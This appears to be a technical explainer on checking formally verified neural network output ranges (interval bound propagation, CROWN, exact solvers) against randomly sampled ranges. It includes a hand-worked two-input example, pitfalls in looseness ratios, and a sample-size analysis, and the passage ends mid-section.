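# Checking verified neural network output ranges with random samples

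## Verified, true and sampled output ranges

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. For many uses, it matters how low or high an output can go. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of control, where an out-of-range command from a network can lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit. Output ranges also matter in image classification, where a network computes a score for each label. If the right label's lowest score over all slightly altered versions of a picture is above every other label's highest score, no such alteration can change the answer.

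There are two ways to estimate the range of outputs a neural network can produce on a given set of inputs. A formal verifier is a program that uses the network's weights to compute an interval guaranteed to contain the output for every input in the set. A simpler method is to test the network on a large number of inputs and record the smallest and largest outputs. The verifier's interval may be far too wide and the test inputs may miss the extremes, so people often compare the two. How to interpret the comparison depends on the true range, the interval the outputs actually fill, which is unknown for most networks.

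### The three ranges

The *input domain* is the set of inputs under study. It is usually a box, meaning that each input variable can take any value between its lower and upper limits, independently of the others. For a picture, the box might let every pixel vary slightly around its recorded value. A network with several outputs has a range for each, and the definitions below apply to one output at a time.

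The *true range* is the interval from the smallest to the largest output the network takes on the input domain. Both ends exist, because the usual kinds of network are continuous functions and the box includes its own edges. The *verified range* is an interval that a formal method computes and that is supposed to contain the true range. The *sampled range* is the interval from the smallest to the largest output on some finite set of inputs from the domain. Together the three intervals have six ends, and everything else rests on their order:

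> verified minimum ≤ true minimum ≤ sampled minimum ≤ sampled maximum ≤ true maximum ≤ verified maximum

The inner inequalities always hold. Every sampled output is one of the network's outputs on the domain, so it cannot lie below the true minimum or above the true maximum, however few or badly chosen the inputs are. The first and last inequalities both hold only if the verified range is *sound*, meaning that it contains the true range. A method is sound if it always produces such ranges. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses the same chain for every neuron inside a network as well as for its output.

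A proof can establish that a method is sound, but a program that implements the method may still have bugs. Rounding is a smaller problem. LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool and the other leading ones use floating-point arithmetic, so the guarantee holds only up to rounding error.

A range can be sound but too wide to be useful. For example, the interval from minus a billion to plus a billion contains every output of almost any network. Dutta and colleagues therefore define the problem as finding an interval that contains every output and whose ends each lie within a chosen tolerance of the true extreme. Few fast methods can guarantee this, so it helps to measure how far a given range falls short. *Looseness* is the width of the verified range divided by the width of the true range. It is at least 1 for any sound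 range and exactly 1 for a perfect one.

The literature has no settled name for this ratio, and some papers invert it. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, report the same quotient as "tightness", so a higher tightness means a worse bound. For networks with several outputs, they add up the widths before dividing. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) also uses the name "tightness", but with the true width in the numerator. A value of 1 is again perfect, and values near 0 mean that the bounds are arbitrarily imprecise.

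### Why the true range is hard to compute

Most work on the problem concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron in such a network adds a constant (the bias) to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. So each neuron is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and finding the extremes of such a function is a routine linear programming problem. The network as a whole consists of many of these flat pieces joined at their edges, and its maximum is the highest point on any of them.

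The difficulty is the number of pieces. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give its order of growth as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, ℓ−1 the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. For five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is about 10^17. They also prove that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. Settling for an approximate maximum does not help in general, because getting within any fixed factor of the true maximum is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm.

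*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking an upper limit on the output is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. Using four ReLUs per clause, it builds a network whose maximum over a box is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold together. Anyone who could compute this maximum quickly could also quickly decide whether the whole formula can be true, which is one of the classic hard problems of computer science.

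Soltanalian also shows, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on all networks of this kind, even with small random noise added to every weight and bias. Their difficulty therefore does not depend on finely tuned weights.

These theorems cover the worst case, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks. Exact methods do succeed on some networks of useful size, but nobody can be sure in advance that they will work on a particular network.

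### Trading cost against width

Three families of methods produce verified ranges, and they differ mainly in how much computing they spend to get a narrower interval.

*Interval bound propagation*, or IBP, needs the least computation, about as much as running the network twice. It starts from the limits on the inputs and works forward, computing for each neuron an interval that must contain its value. The largest possible value of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight, and the smallest uses the reverse. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. *TorchLean* (2026) argues that IBP is sound because the input limits are sound by definition and each step produces a sound interval from sound intervals.

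IBP's output ranges can be wider than the true ranges because it keeps one interval per neuron and ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other, so it allows for combinations of values that no input produces. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) includes a theorem that the intervals can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the true range does not grow at all. This can happen, for example, when each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. IBP passes the whole box to the next layer, including the empty corners, and the sides grow by a factor of √2 again. After eight layers the square is back in its original position, but the IBP box has sides 16 times too long.

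*Linear relaxation* keeps some of the connections. It bounds each neuron with two linear functions of the network's inputs instead of two numbers. One function stays below the neuron's value everywhere on the box, and the other stays above it. Weighted sums add no error, and only a ReLU that can be both on and off within the box needs an approximation, which the example below shows in detail. The standard method of this type is CROWN, also known as DeepPoly. It needs an interval for each neuron before it can start, so programs such as LeCates and Wu's run IBP first. α-CROWN refines the method by adjusting the free parameters of the approximation step by step to narrow the final range. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) rank IBP as the fastest and loosest method, and α-CROWN as slower but the tightest of those that stop short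 of an exact answer.

According to estimates collected by Fingerhut and colleagues, CROWN takes longer than a single run of the network by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The running times are still practical. On 11 sets of test problems from the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, LeCates and Wu's α-CROWN program took between 2 and 15 seconds per problem on average with a graphics processor. Their comparison also shows that a verified range depends on the program and its settings as well as on the network. They ran another α-CROWN implementation with the same number of optimisation steps and the same learning rate, and on one set of problems the average widths were 43.4 for their program and 48.4 for the other.

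*Exact solvers* find the true range itself, up to a small tolerance. One approach writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Dutta and colleagues use one such variable t per ReLU, which must be 0 or 1. If z is the weighted sum going into the neuron, a its output and K a very large constant, the constraints are

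> a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ z + K·t, a ≤ K·(1 − t)

Setting t = 0 forces a to equal z, so the neuron is on, and setting t = 1 forces a to be zero. The solver then has to search over the zeros and ones, which again leads to exponential running time. In 2017 Dutta and colleagues gave their program 20 minutes for each of 1,400 random networks, 100 for each combination of size and share of non-zero weights. When about half of the weights were zero, it solved all 100 networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, in half a second on average. It solved 64 out of 100 with five inputs and eight hidden layers of ten, and none with ten inputs and five hidden layers of fifty. Sparser networks were much easier, and the program solved 99 out of 100 at that last size when about one weight in twenty was non-zero.

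Solvers have improved a lot since then. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), the winner, α,β-CROWN, mostly relies on branch and bound, which combines the two ideas. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being on or off, computes a linear relaxation for each, and splits further only the cases that remain unresolved. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming. If branch and bound runs out of time, the bounds on the remaining cases still give a sound range, but a wider one.

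Competition verifiers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output can exceed 20, but a series of these questions can be used to find a range. Dutta and colleagues did this with Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, by asking about smaller and smaller intervals until they had located each end of the range.

When an exact solver finishes, its range can be used to measure how loose the faster methods are. Marzari and colleagues computed the true and α-CROWN ranges for a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer, on a small box around one image. For the first of its ten outputs, the true range was [−17.26, −15.49] and the α-CROWN range was [−17.77, −15.2], a looseness of 1.45. Across all ten outputs, the looseness ranged from 1.33 to 1.48. These results cover only one network and one image, so they are weak evidence about others.

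### An example worked by hand

The same paper includes a network small enough to solve by hand. Marzari and colleagues devised it to illustrate their own probabilistic method, but it also illustrates the three kinds of range. It has two inputs, two hidden layers with two ReLUs each, one output and no biases. The input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and x₂ between −1 and 3. The table shows each step of IBP through the network, with one line per quantity.

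| Quantity | Formula | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2x₁ + x₂ | [−5, 7] |
| z₂ | −3x₁ + 4x₂ | [−10, 18] |
| a₁ | max(0, z₁) | [0, 7] |
| a₂ | max(0, z₂) | [0, 18] |
| u₁ | 4a₁ − 2a₂ | [−36, 28] |
| u₂ | 2a₁ + a₂ | [0, 32] |
| b₁ | max(0, u₁) | [0, 28] |
| b₂ | max(0, u₂) | [0, 32] |
| output y | −2b₁ + b₂ | [−56, 32] |

For example, by the sign rule, z₂ is largest when x₁ is smallest, because the weight on x₁ is negative (−3), and x₂ is largest. This gives 6 + 12 = 18. The other lines work the same way, and the verified range is [−56, 32].

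The output cannot reach the lower bound of −56. That would require b₁ = 28 and b₂ = 0, but b₁ is 28 only when a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 0, which makes b₂ 14. Those values of a₁ and a₂ cannot occur together either, since a₁ reaches 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where a₂ is 6. The output also cannot reach the upper bound of 32, because that would require a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 18 at once, and these values occur at opposite ends of the range of x₁.

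**CROWN.** Linear relaxation recovers part of this lost information. For the neuron b₁, whose sum u₁ lies between −36 and 28, the ReLU graph is flat from (−36, 0) to the origin and then rises to (28, 28). The line joining the two endpoints lies on or above the graph, so b₁ is at most 0.4375·u₁ + 15.75. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Marzari and colleagues always use α = 0, which gives b₁ ≥ 0.

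To bound the output from below, CROWN has to bound b₁ from above, because b₁ enters with the weight −2. Replacing b₁ by the long side of the triangle, and b₂ by u₂, which is never negative, gives

> y ≥ −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5

Both b₁ and b₂ grow with a₁, but they affect the output in opposite directions. The formula lets these effects partly cancel, whereas IBP counted the worst case of each. Treating a₁ and a₂ the same way gives a lower bound in terms of the inputs alone, y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875. Its minimum on the box is −42, at the corner (2, 3). The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3, so the paper's CROWN range is [−42, 24.3].

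Only one free slope α affects the lower end, the one for a₂. With the other intervals as they are, raising it from 0 to 7/88, or about 0.08, improves the bound from −42 to about −40.7. α-CROWN automates this sort of tuning. Raising the slope to 1 makes the bound −66, which is worse than IBP. The usual rule of thumb, as LeCates and Wu describe it, would still choose 1, because it uses that slope whenever the neuron's interval extends at least as far above zero as below. A program can always compute two sound bounds and keep the better one.

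**The true range.** With only four ReLUs the exact answer takes a few lines. Since a₁ and a₂ are never negative, neither is u₂, and b₂ is simply 2a₁ + a₂. That leaves two cases, depending on whether b₁ is off or on:

- if a₂ ≥ 2a₁, then b₁ = 0 and y = 2a₁ + a₂;
- if a₂ < 2a₁, then b₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ and y = −6a₁ + 5a₂.

The output is never negative in the first case, so the minimum must come from the second, where a₁ is positive. If a₂ is 0, then 4x₂ ≤ 3x₁, so x₂ is at most 1.5, a₁ is at most 2·2 + 1.5 = 5.5, and y is at least −33. If a₂ is positive, then y = −27x₁ + 14x₂ and x₂ is greater than ¾x₁, so y is greater than −16.5x₁, which is at least −33. The minimum is therefore −33, reached at the input (2, 1.5).

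The maximum of y is 132/7, about 18.86, at the input (6/7, 3). In the first case, if a₁ is 0, then y equals a₂ and is at most 18. If a₁ is positive, so is a₂, and y = x₁ + 6x₂. The condition a₂ ≥ 2a₁ then becomes x₁ ≤ (2/7)x₂, so y is at most (44/7)x₂, which is 132/7 when x₂ = 3. In the second case, y is negative when a₂ is 0. When a₂ is positive, y = −27x₁ + 14x₂ with x₁ above (2/7)x₂, so y is again below (44/7)x₂. Marzari and colleagues, who used a mixed-integer solver, report 18.89, which is about 0.03 too high by this calculation.

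Neither extreme lies at a corner of the box. Both are at points where an edge of the box meets a line along which some neuron switches between on and off. Someone who tested only the four corners would get the outputs 2, −18, 18 and −12, and so a sampled range of [−18, 18]. Together with IBP this fills in the whole chain:

> −56 ≤ −33 ≤ −18 ≤ 18 ≤ 18.86 ≤ 32

The corners come within 1 of the true maximum and miss the true minimum by 15.

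With the true range in hand, the looseness of both methods follows by division.

| Method | Range | Width | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−56, 32] | 88 | 1.70 |
| CROWN | [−42, 24.3] | 66.3 | 1.28 |
| True range | [−33, 18.86] | 51.86 | 1 |

IBP overshoots the true minimum by 23 and the true maximum by about 13, and CROWN by 9 and about 5.4.

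## Drawing the samples and computing the ratio

For most networks the true range is out of reach, and the sampled range has to stand in for it. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Fix the input domain, and use the same limits, input scaling and output units for the verifier and the sampler.
2. Give both programs the same weights, and test that the two copies of the network return the same outputs.
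3. Run the verifier and keep both ends of the verified range.
4. Draw random points uniformly from the input domain and add corners of the box.
5. Run the network on all these points. Keep the smallest and largest outputs, and the inputs that gave them.
6. Compute the gap between the two ranges at each end, and then the ratio of their widths.
7. Record the random seed, the number of samples, the numerical precision and the software versions.

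### Matching the two copies of the network

The verifier and the sampler often run in different programs, so they use different copies of the network. This can go wrong if the copies are scaled differently, as they are in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. ACAS Xu is a set of networks that output steering advice to keep aircraft from colliding. To convert its own version to the one used in the VNN-COMP competition, MathWorks shifts each of the five inputs, divides it by a constant (60,261 for the first), and adjusts the first layer's weights to match. It then changes the last layer to subtract about 7.5 from each output and divide the result by about 374.

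If someone verified the rescaled network but sampled the original, the sampled widths would be 374 times too large. The ratio would probably be far below 1, which would make the mistake obvious. Verifying the original and sampling the rescaled network is more dangerous, because the ratio would be 374 times too large and would look like the result of a very loose bound.

The outputs of the MathWorks version also have the opposite sign, so the example changes one of the verifier's settings to account for this. A sign error turns a range of [2, 10] into [−10, −2]. Because the width stays the same, the error can be detected from the gaps at the two ends but not from the ratio of widths.

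Many verifiers read networks in ONNX, an open file format for moving a network from one program to another. Wang, Chu and Crepaldi's *Export a PyTorch model to ONNX* recommends running the original and the exported copy on the same input and comparing their outputs, and demonstrates this with one random image. Fingerhut and colleagues compared the two on 512 random inputs for every network they exported. They also checked the range returned by IBP, which on their networks has to match a range they could compute independently. The widths of the two ranges agreed to within about one part in a million.

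A few hundred inputs are enough for this purpose. Swapped inputs, a missing layer or wrong scaling would change the output almost everywhere, so nearly any input would expose the error. The test inputs should come from the input domain. Differences in the last few digits of the outputs are normal.

### The gap at each end and the measured ratio

The lower gap is the sampled minimum minus the verified minimum, and the upper gap is the verified maximum minus the sampled maximum. The *measured ratio* is the verified width divided by the sampled width. The verified width is the sampled width plus the two gaps, so

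> measured ratio = 1 + (lower gap + upper gap) / sampled width

The two-input network from the previous section shows how much the ratio depends on the sample. IBP gave the range [−56, 32] and CROWN gave [−42, 24.3]. The table compares both ranges with the outputs at three sets of test points: the two corners where both inputs are at their lower limits or both are at their upper limits, all four corners, and a grid of 25 points with a spacing of 1. The last line uses the true range.

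| Points tested | Range of outputs | IBP lower gap | IBP upper gap | IBP ratio | CROWN ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | [−12, 2] | 44 | 30 | 6.29 | 4.74 |
| Four corners | [−18, 18] | 38 | 14 | 2.44 | 1.84 |
| 25-point grid | [−30, 18] | 26 | 14 | 1.83 | 1.38 |
| (True range) | [−33, 18.86] | 23 | 13.14 | 1.70 | 1.28 |

The verified ranges are the same in every line, and only the sample changes. In general,

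> measured ratio = looseness × (true width / sampled width)

For IBP and the grid, the measured ratio is 1.70 × 1.08, where the first factor is the looseness. The second factor is never below 1, so the measured ratio is never below the looseness. Without the true range, we can't tell from the ratio how much each factor contributes.

A ratio of widths also doesn't show whether one end of the verified range is loose or wrong. Suppose the sampled range is [0, 10]. The verified ranges [−1, 11], [0, 12] and [−3, 9] are all 12 wide, so each gives a ratio of 1.2. If the output has to stay below 11.5, [−1, 11] proves that it does, but [0, 12] does not. The range [−3, 9] is wrong, since the network produced an output of 10. Its upper gap is −1, and a negative gap means the range is unsound or the two copies don't match, unless the gap is small enough to be rounding error.

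### Grid points, random points and corners

An even grid leaves smaller holes than random points do. *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) is about choosing the settings for training a network, but the same geometry applies here because the best point may lie in the largest hole between the points tested. An even grid is optimal with one input, but the best arrangement with more is unknown. For k points and d inputs, the largest hole in any arrangement is at least of the order of k^(−1/d), while uniform random points leave one of the order of (ln k / k)^(1/d). These differ by a factor of (ln k)^(1/d), which for 1,000 points, ignoring constants, is about 7 with one input, 2.6 with two and only 1.2 with ten.

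A grid becomes less practical as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, even three values per input make 3.5 billion points. A grid also wastes points when only a few inputs matter. For example, a grid of 10,000 points over four inputs has only ten values of each input. If the output depends on just one input, the grid tests ten different cases, while 10,000 random points test 10,000. This is because random points are still random when some of their coordinates are ignored, a fact that *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (2017) relies on.

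A grid is therefore a good choice for one or two inputs. Beyond that, random points are the usual choice, and they also let one add more samples at any time. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (2022) points out that random points too leave large holes when there are many inputs. The next section covers how many samples it takes to fill them.

Uniform random points practically never land on a corner of the box, so it makes sense to add the corners separately. A function that consistently rises or consistently falls with each input reaches its minimum and maximum at corners. But a box with d inputs has 2^d corners, which is 4,096 for 12 inputs and about 10^30 for 100. Fingerhut and colleagues test all corners for up to 12 inputs. Above 12, they test only the corner with every input at its lower limit and the corner with every input at its upper limit.

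These two corners give the extremes if the output rises with every input. If it rises with some inputs and falls with others, the extremes are at corners that mix upper and lower limits, and these two can be almost useless. In the table above, they gave a range of [−12, 2], while all four corners gave [−18, 18]. It is best to note whether each extreme came from a random point or a corner, because statistical guarantees apply only to the random points.

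### What to record

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Reusing a seed should produce the same sample, but it may not. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation of a widely used machine learning library, warns that results can differ between releases, between platforms, and between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, even with identical seeds. Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own generators, which need to be seeded separately.

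Computers round after every addition, so both the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the additions affect the last digits of the result. A record should state whether the network ran in 16-, 32- or 64-bit arithmetic, and on what kind of processor.

The inputs that gave the smallest and largest sampled outputs are more useful than the random seed. Anyone can reproduce the sampled range, up to rounding, by running the network on those two inputs on any machine. They are also good starting points for a later search for inputs that give more extreme outputs.

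### Several outputs

A network with several outputs has a measured ratio for each. Adding up the widths first, as Fingerhut and colleagues do, gives a single number, but the widest output dominates it. Suppose one output has a verified width of 110 and a sampled width of 100, and another has a verified width of 5 and a sampled width of 1. The separate ratios are 1.1 and 5, and the combined ratio is 115/101, or 1.14. The combined ratio also depends on the units. Expressing the second output in a unit a thousand times smaller would change its widths to 5,000 and 1,000, and the combined ratio to 4.65. Reporting the ratios separately, or at least the worst one, is safer.

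Another option is to take the largest deviation over all outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, do this for networks that turn camera images into robot arm movements. They convert each output into the units of the actual command, then divide half the verified width by the largest change from the normal action they could find. The normal action may not be in the middle of the verified range, so a sound range can in principle give a ratio as low as one half.

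The ratio also depends on how the output is defined. Fingerhut and colleagues trained networks to predict the fill levels of two connected tanks. For eight-layer networks, the ratio was 1.08 when they predicted the next levels and 1.37 when they predicted the change in the levels.

### Several input sets

One box is weak evidence about a verifier, so studies usually test many and report a summary. They can average the widths and then divide, or divide for each input set and then average the ratios. The results can be very different, as two invented input sets show:

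| Input set | Verified width | Sampled width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.01 | 51 |

The average of the two ratios is about 26, while the ratio of the average widths is 5.755/5.005, or 1.15. In absolute terms, the bound is 1 too wide on A and only 0.5 too wide on B. The ratio for B is so large only because the output barely varies there, which can happen when nearly all the neurons that could change it are off. If the output did not vary at all, the sampled width would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

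A small sampling error on B also has a large effect on the average of the ratios. If a better sample found a width of 0.02 instead of 0.01, that average would fall from 26 to 13, while the ratio of the averages would stay at 1.15.

The average of the ratios also depends on which width is the numerator. Dividing sampled by verified widths gives 0.91 and 0.02, which average 0.46. This corresponds to a verified-to-sampled ratio of 2.2 instead of 26. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) has a similar example in which the same program timings make a new system look 2.6 times faster or 2.6 times slower than the old one on average.

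Using more input sets does not solve the problem. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), a paper on mass spectrometry, finds that the mean of many ratios has a bias that does not shrink with more measurements and is usually much larger than the bias of the ratio of the means. The comparison is inexact because repeated measurements there estimate one underlying ratio, whereas a bound really can be tighter on one input set than on another.

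Fingerhut and colleagues average the widths before computing the ratio so that input sets with a small range do not dominate, but a bad result on such a set then barely affects the ratio. In the invented example, a user cannot tell from the ratio of 1.15 whether the output moves by less than 0.1 on B.

Huang and colleagues instead report the median and upper percentiles of the separate ratios. They bounded the outputs with zonotopes, which represent each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. This keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that IBP loses. For one network trained to have narrow verified ranges, the median over 15 input sets was 16.4 and the 90th percentile was 30.6. For nine networks trained in other ways, the medians were between 509 and 1,239.

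Their denominator came from a gradient-guided search, which found deviations 2.2 to 2.7 times larger than 1,000 random samples did. Using only the random samples would have made the ratios larger by about the same factor.

Some studies compare verifiers with each other without sampling. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, report how much wider or narrower other tools' ranges are than those of their own method, averaged over 100 random networks of each size. α-CROWN's ranges were between 24.5% narrower and 26.6% wider, depending on the network size. These comparisons have no sampling error, but they don't show how far any tool's range is from the true range. Measured ratios give the same ranking if the methods are tested on the same networks and samples, because the sampled width then cancels out.

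### A published comparison

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff's October 2026 study is an example of the whole procedure. Their *mixed-monotone* network is the difference of two subnetworks with no negative weights, so raising an input never lowers either subnetwork's output. The first subnetwork's output at the lowest corner of the box minus the second's at the highest corner is therefore a sound lower bound on the network's output, and swapping the corners gives an upper bound.

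This bound can still be loose, because the two subnetworks may rise together and cancel out. One of the paper's examples is a function that goes from 0 up to 1 and back to 0. Splitting it into two rising functions one way gives the range [−2, 2], and another way gives [−1, 1].

For the main comparison, they trained five networks for each number of layers to imitate a wavy function of a single input. They tested each network on 100 intervals with a radius of 0.05, using 800 uniform random points and the two endpoints of each interval. All four bounding methods ran on the same networks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ratio over the five networks.

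| Layers | IBP | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 ± 0.55 | 1.08 ± 0.01 | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.001 ± 0.000 |
| 3 | 2.00 ± 0.43 | 1.14 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.004 ± 0.002 |
| 4 | 1.17 ± 0.12 | 1.16 ± 0.05 | 1.13 ± 0.04 | 1.002 ± 0.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 ± 0.08 | 1.25 ± 0.10 | 1.18 ± 0.04 | 1.002 ± 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.05 ± 0.08 | 1.44 ± 0.07 | 1.26 ± 0.06 | 1.002 ± 0.001 |

Fingerhut and colleagues state that their ratio is an upper bound on the ratio to the exact range. With α-CROWN, the ratio to the exact range is therefore at most about 1.004 on average. The sampled range must also be very close to the exact range, or the ratio they report would be larger. This is expected with a single input, since 800 points in an interval 0.1 wide are on average little more than 0.0001 apart. The result is good evidence about these networks, but a single input is the easiest case for sampling.

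The standard deviations measure how much the trained networks differ, not the sampling error. That error raises the ratio for every network, so averaging over networks does not remove it.

Zonotopes and CROWN get looser with depth, as expected, but IBP gets tighter because of the architecture. Without negative weights, IBP returns exactly the bound from the two corners, and impossible combinations arise only in the final subtraction. The IBP column is therefore not evidence that IBP works well on ordinary deep networks.

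α-CROWN's precision was also expensive. With eight layers it took 4.3 seconds per interval, against 54 milliseconds for CROWN and about 2 for IBP.

The study's other comparisons between methods use the two-corner bound on mixed-monotone networks and zonotopes on ordinary networks trained on the same data. In one comparison, with eight-layer networks and the same radius of 0.05, the ratios were 1.19 for the mixed-monotone networks and 1.38 for the ordinary ones. Because the networks differ, the sampled widths no longer cancel, and the difference in ratios may come from the networks as much as from the bounding methods.

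Retraining alone can change the ratio considerably. The same experiment used newly trained mixed-monotone networks, and those with two layers had an average ratio of 5.92, compared with 3.58 in the table. Fingerhut and colleagues attribute such differences to the separate training, although this one is larger than we would expect from the spread within either group.

They also tested networks with up to 100 inputs, all varying by up to 0.5 in either direction. Here they mark a result if at least one of the trained networks predicted poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is perfect). They say they do not use marked results to compare architectures or methods.

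| Inputs | Two-corner bound, mixed-monotone networks | Zonotopes, ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.045 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.054 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.050 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 1.073 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 1.105 | 152 (marked) |
| 100 | 1.167 | 360 (marked) |

Both of the very large zonotope ratios are marked, but the main text gives one of them, 360, without its mark and uses it as evidence that the new architecture handles many inputs better. Under the study's rule, the comparison should stop at 20 inputs, where the ratios are 1.07 and 1.77.

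The samples also cover less in the lower half of this table, because they include only two corners for networks with 20 or more inputs. This can have only a limited effect on the mixed-monotone networks, whose ratio is 1.167 at 100 inputs. Their verified range contains the true range, so the sampled widths add up to at least 1/1.167, or about 86%, of the true widths. The ordinary networks have no comparable limit, because a ratio of 360 could occur even if the samples missed most of the true range.

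Including the corners can also make a sampled range exact. In another experiment, Fingerhut and colleagues penalised wide verified ranges during training. For three-layer networks that predicted the next fill levels of the tanks, even the smallest penalty reduced the ratio from 1.88 to 1.000, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the tank system, higher levels and a higher inflow never lead to lower levels later. A network that has learned this produces its extreme outputs at the lowest and highest corners, which the sample always includes.

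## How sample size and input dimension limit the sampled range

The *shortfall* is the distance between a sampled extreme and the true extreme on the same side. Random sampling nearly always leaves some shortfall, and its size depends on how much of the input domain gives outputs close to the extreme. Let p(D) be the fraction of the domain, by volume, whose outputs lie within D of the true extreme. A uniform random point misses this part of the domain with probability 1 − p(D). For independent points the probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n points miss is

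> P(shortfall > D) = (1 − p(D))^n ≈ e^(−n·p(D))

The approximation is good when p(D) is small. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2022) solves the same formula for n, the number of points. To keep the chance of a miss down to γ, n must be about −ln γ / p(D), which is 3/p(D) for 95% confidence and 4.6/p(D) for 99%. If one input in a million gives an output within D of the extreme, a sample of a million points misses all such inputs with probability 37%, and reducing this to 5% takes 3 million points.

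The formula assumes that all points come from the same uniform distribution. If they don't, each point has its own chance of missing, and the survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) multiplies these chances together.

The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. It matters because p(D) usually gets much smaller as inputs are added.

### The two-input network

For the small network worked by hand earlier, p(D) has an exact formula. The network's minimum of −33 is at (2, 1.5), on the right edge of the box. Along that edge, the output rises by 14 per unit above this point and by 6 per unit below it. The inputs on the edge whose outputs are within D of the minimum therefore run from D/6 below the point to D/14 above it. The region of such inputs narrows further into the box and ends at a tip on the line where neuron a₂ switches on. Along that line, the output rises by 16.5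 per unit decrease in x₁, so the tip is D/16.5, or 2D/33, from the edge.

So the region is a triangle with base D/6 + D/14 = 5D/21 and height 2D/33. Its area is 5D²/693, and the box has area 16, so p(D) = 5D²/11088.

The maximum of 132/7 is at (6/7, 3), where the top edge meets the line on which b₁ switches on. From there the output falls by 1 per unit going left and by 27 per unit going right. The table gives both triangles and the average shortfall, which is the integral of the miss probability over all D. For p(D) = cD², this average is ½·√(π/(cn)).

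| | Near the minimum | Near the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Base, along the edge | D/6 + D/14 = 5D/21 | D + D/27 = 28D/27 |
| Height, into the box | 2D/33 | 7D/44 |
| Area | 5D²/693 | 49D²/594 |
| p(D) | 5D²/11088 | 49D²/9504 |
| Average shortfall, 10,000 samples | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Average shortfall, 1,000,000 samples | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The formula for the minimum is exact up to D = 15, and the formula for the maximum is exact up to D = 6/7. Above 6/7, inputs near the corner (−2, 3), where the output is 18, also give outputs within D of the maximum. This makes no practical difference here, because the largest output in 10,000 samples is almost never more than 6/7 below the maximum.

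The minimum is harder to find than the maximum because the output is steeper around it, which makes the triangle there smaller. For D = 1, the triangle at the minimum takes up 1/2,218 of the box, and the triangle at the maximum takes up 1/194. Of 10,000 random points, on average about 4.5 land in the smaller triangle and about 52 in the larger one. The chance that none lands in the smaller triangle is 1.1%.

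Sampling works well with only two inputs. With 10,000 samples, the average shortfalls reduce the sampled width to about 51.3, from a true width of 51.9. The measured ratio for IBP would then be about 1.71, compared with its actual looseness of 1.70.

### More inputs

The same calculation works for any number of inputs if the output is linear near a corner of the box and has its extreme there. Let c₁, …, c_d be the amounts by which the output would change along the full length of each side of the box, starting from that corner. The inputs within D of the extreme form a corner piece cut off by a flat surface. With two inputs this is a triangle, which is half of a rectangle. With three it is a pyramid that fills a sixth of a block, and with d inputs the share is 1/d!. So

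> p(D) = D^d / (d! · c₁ · c₂ · … · c_d)

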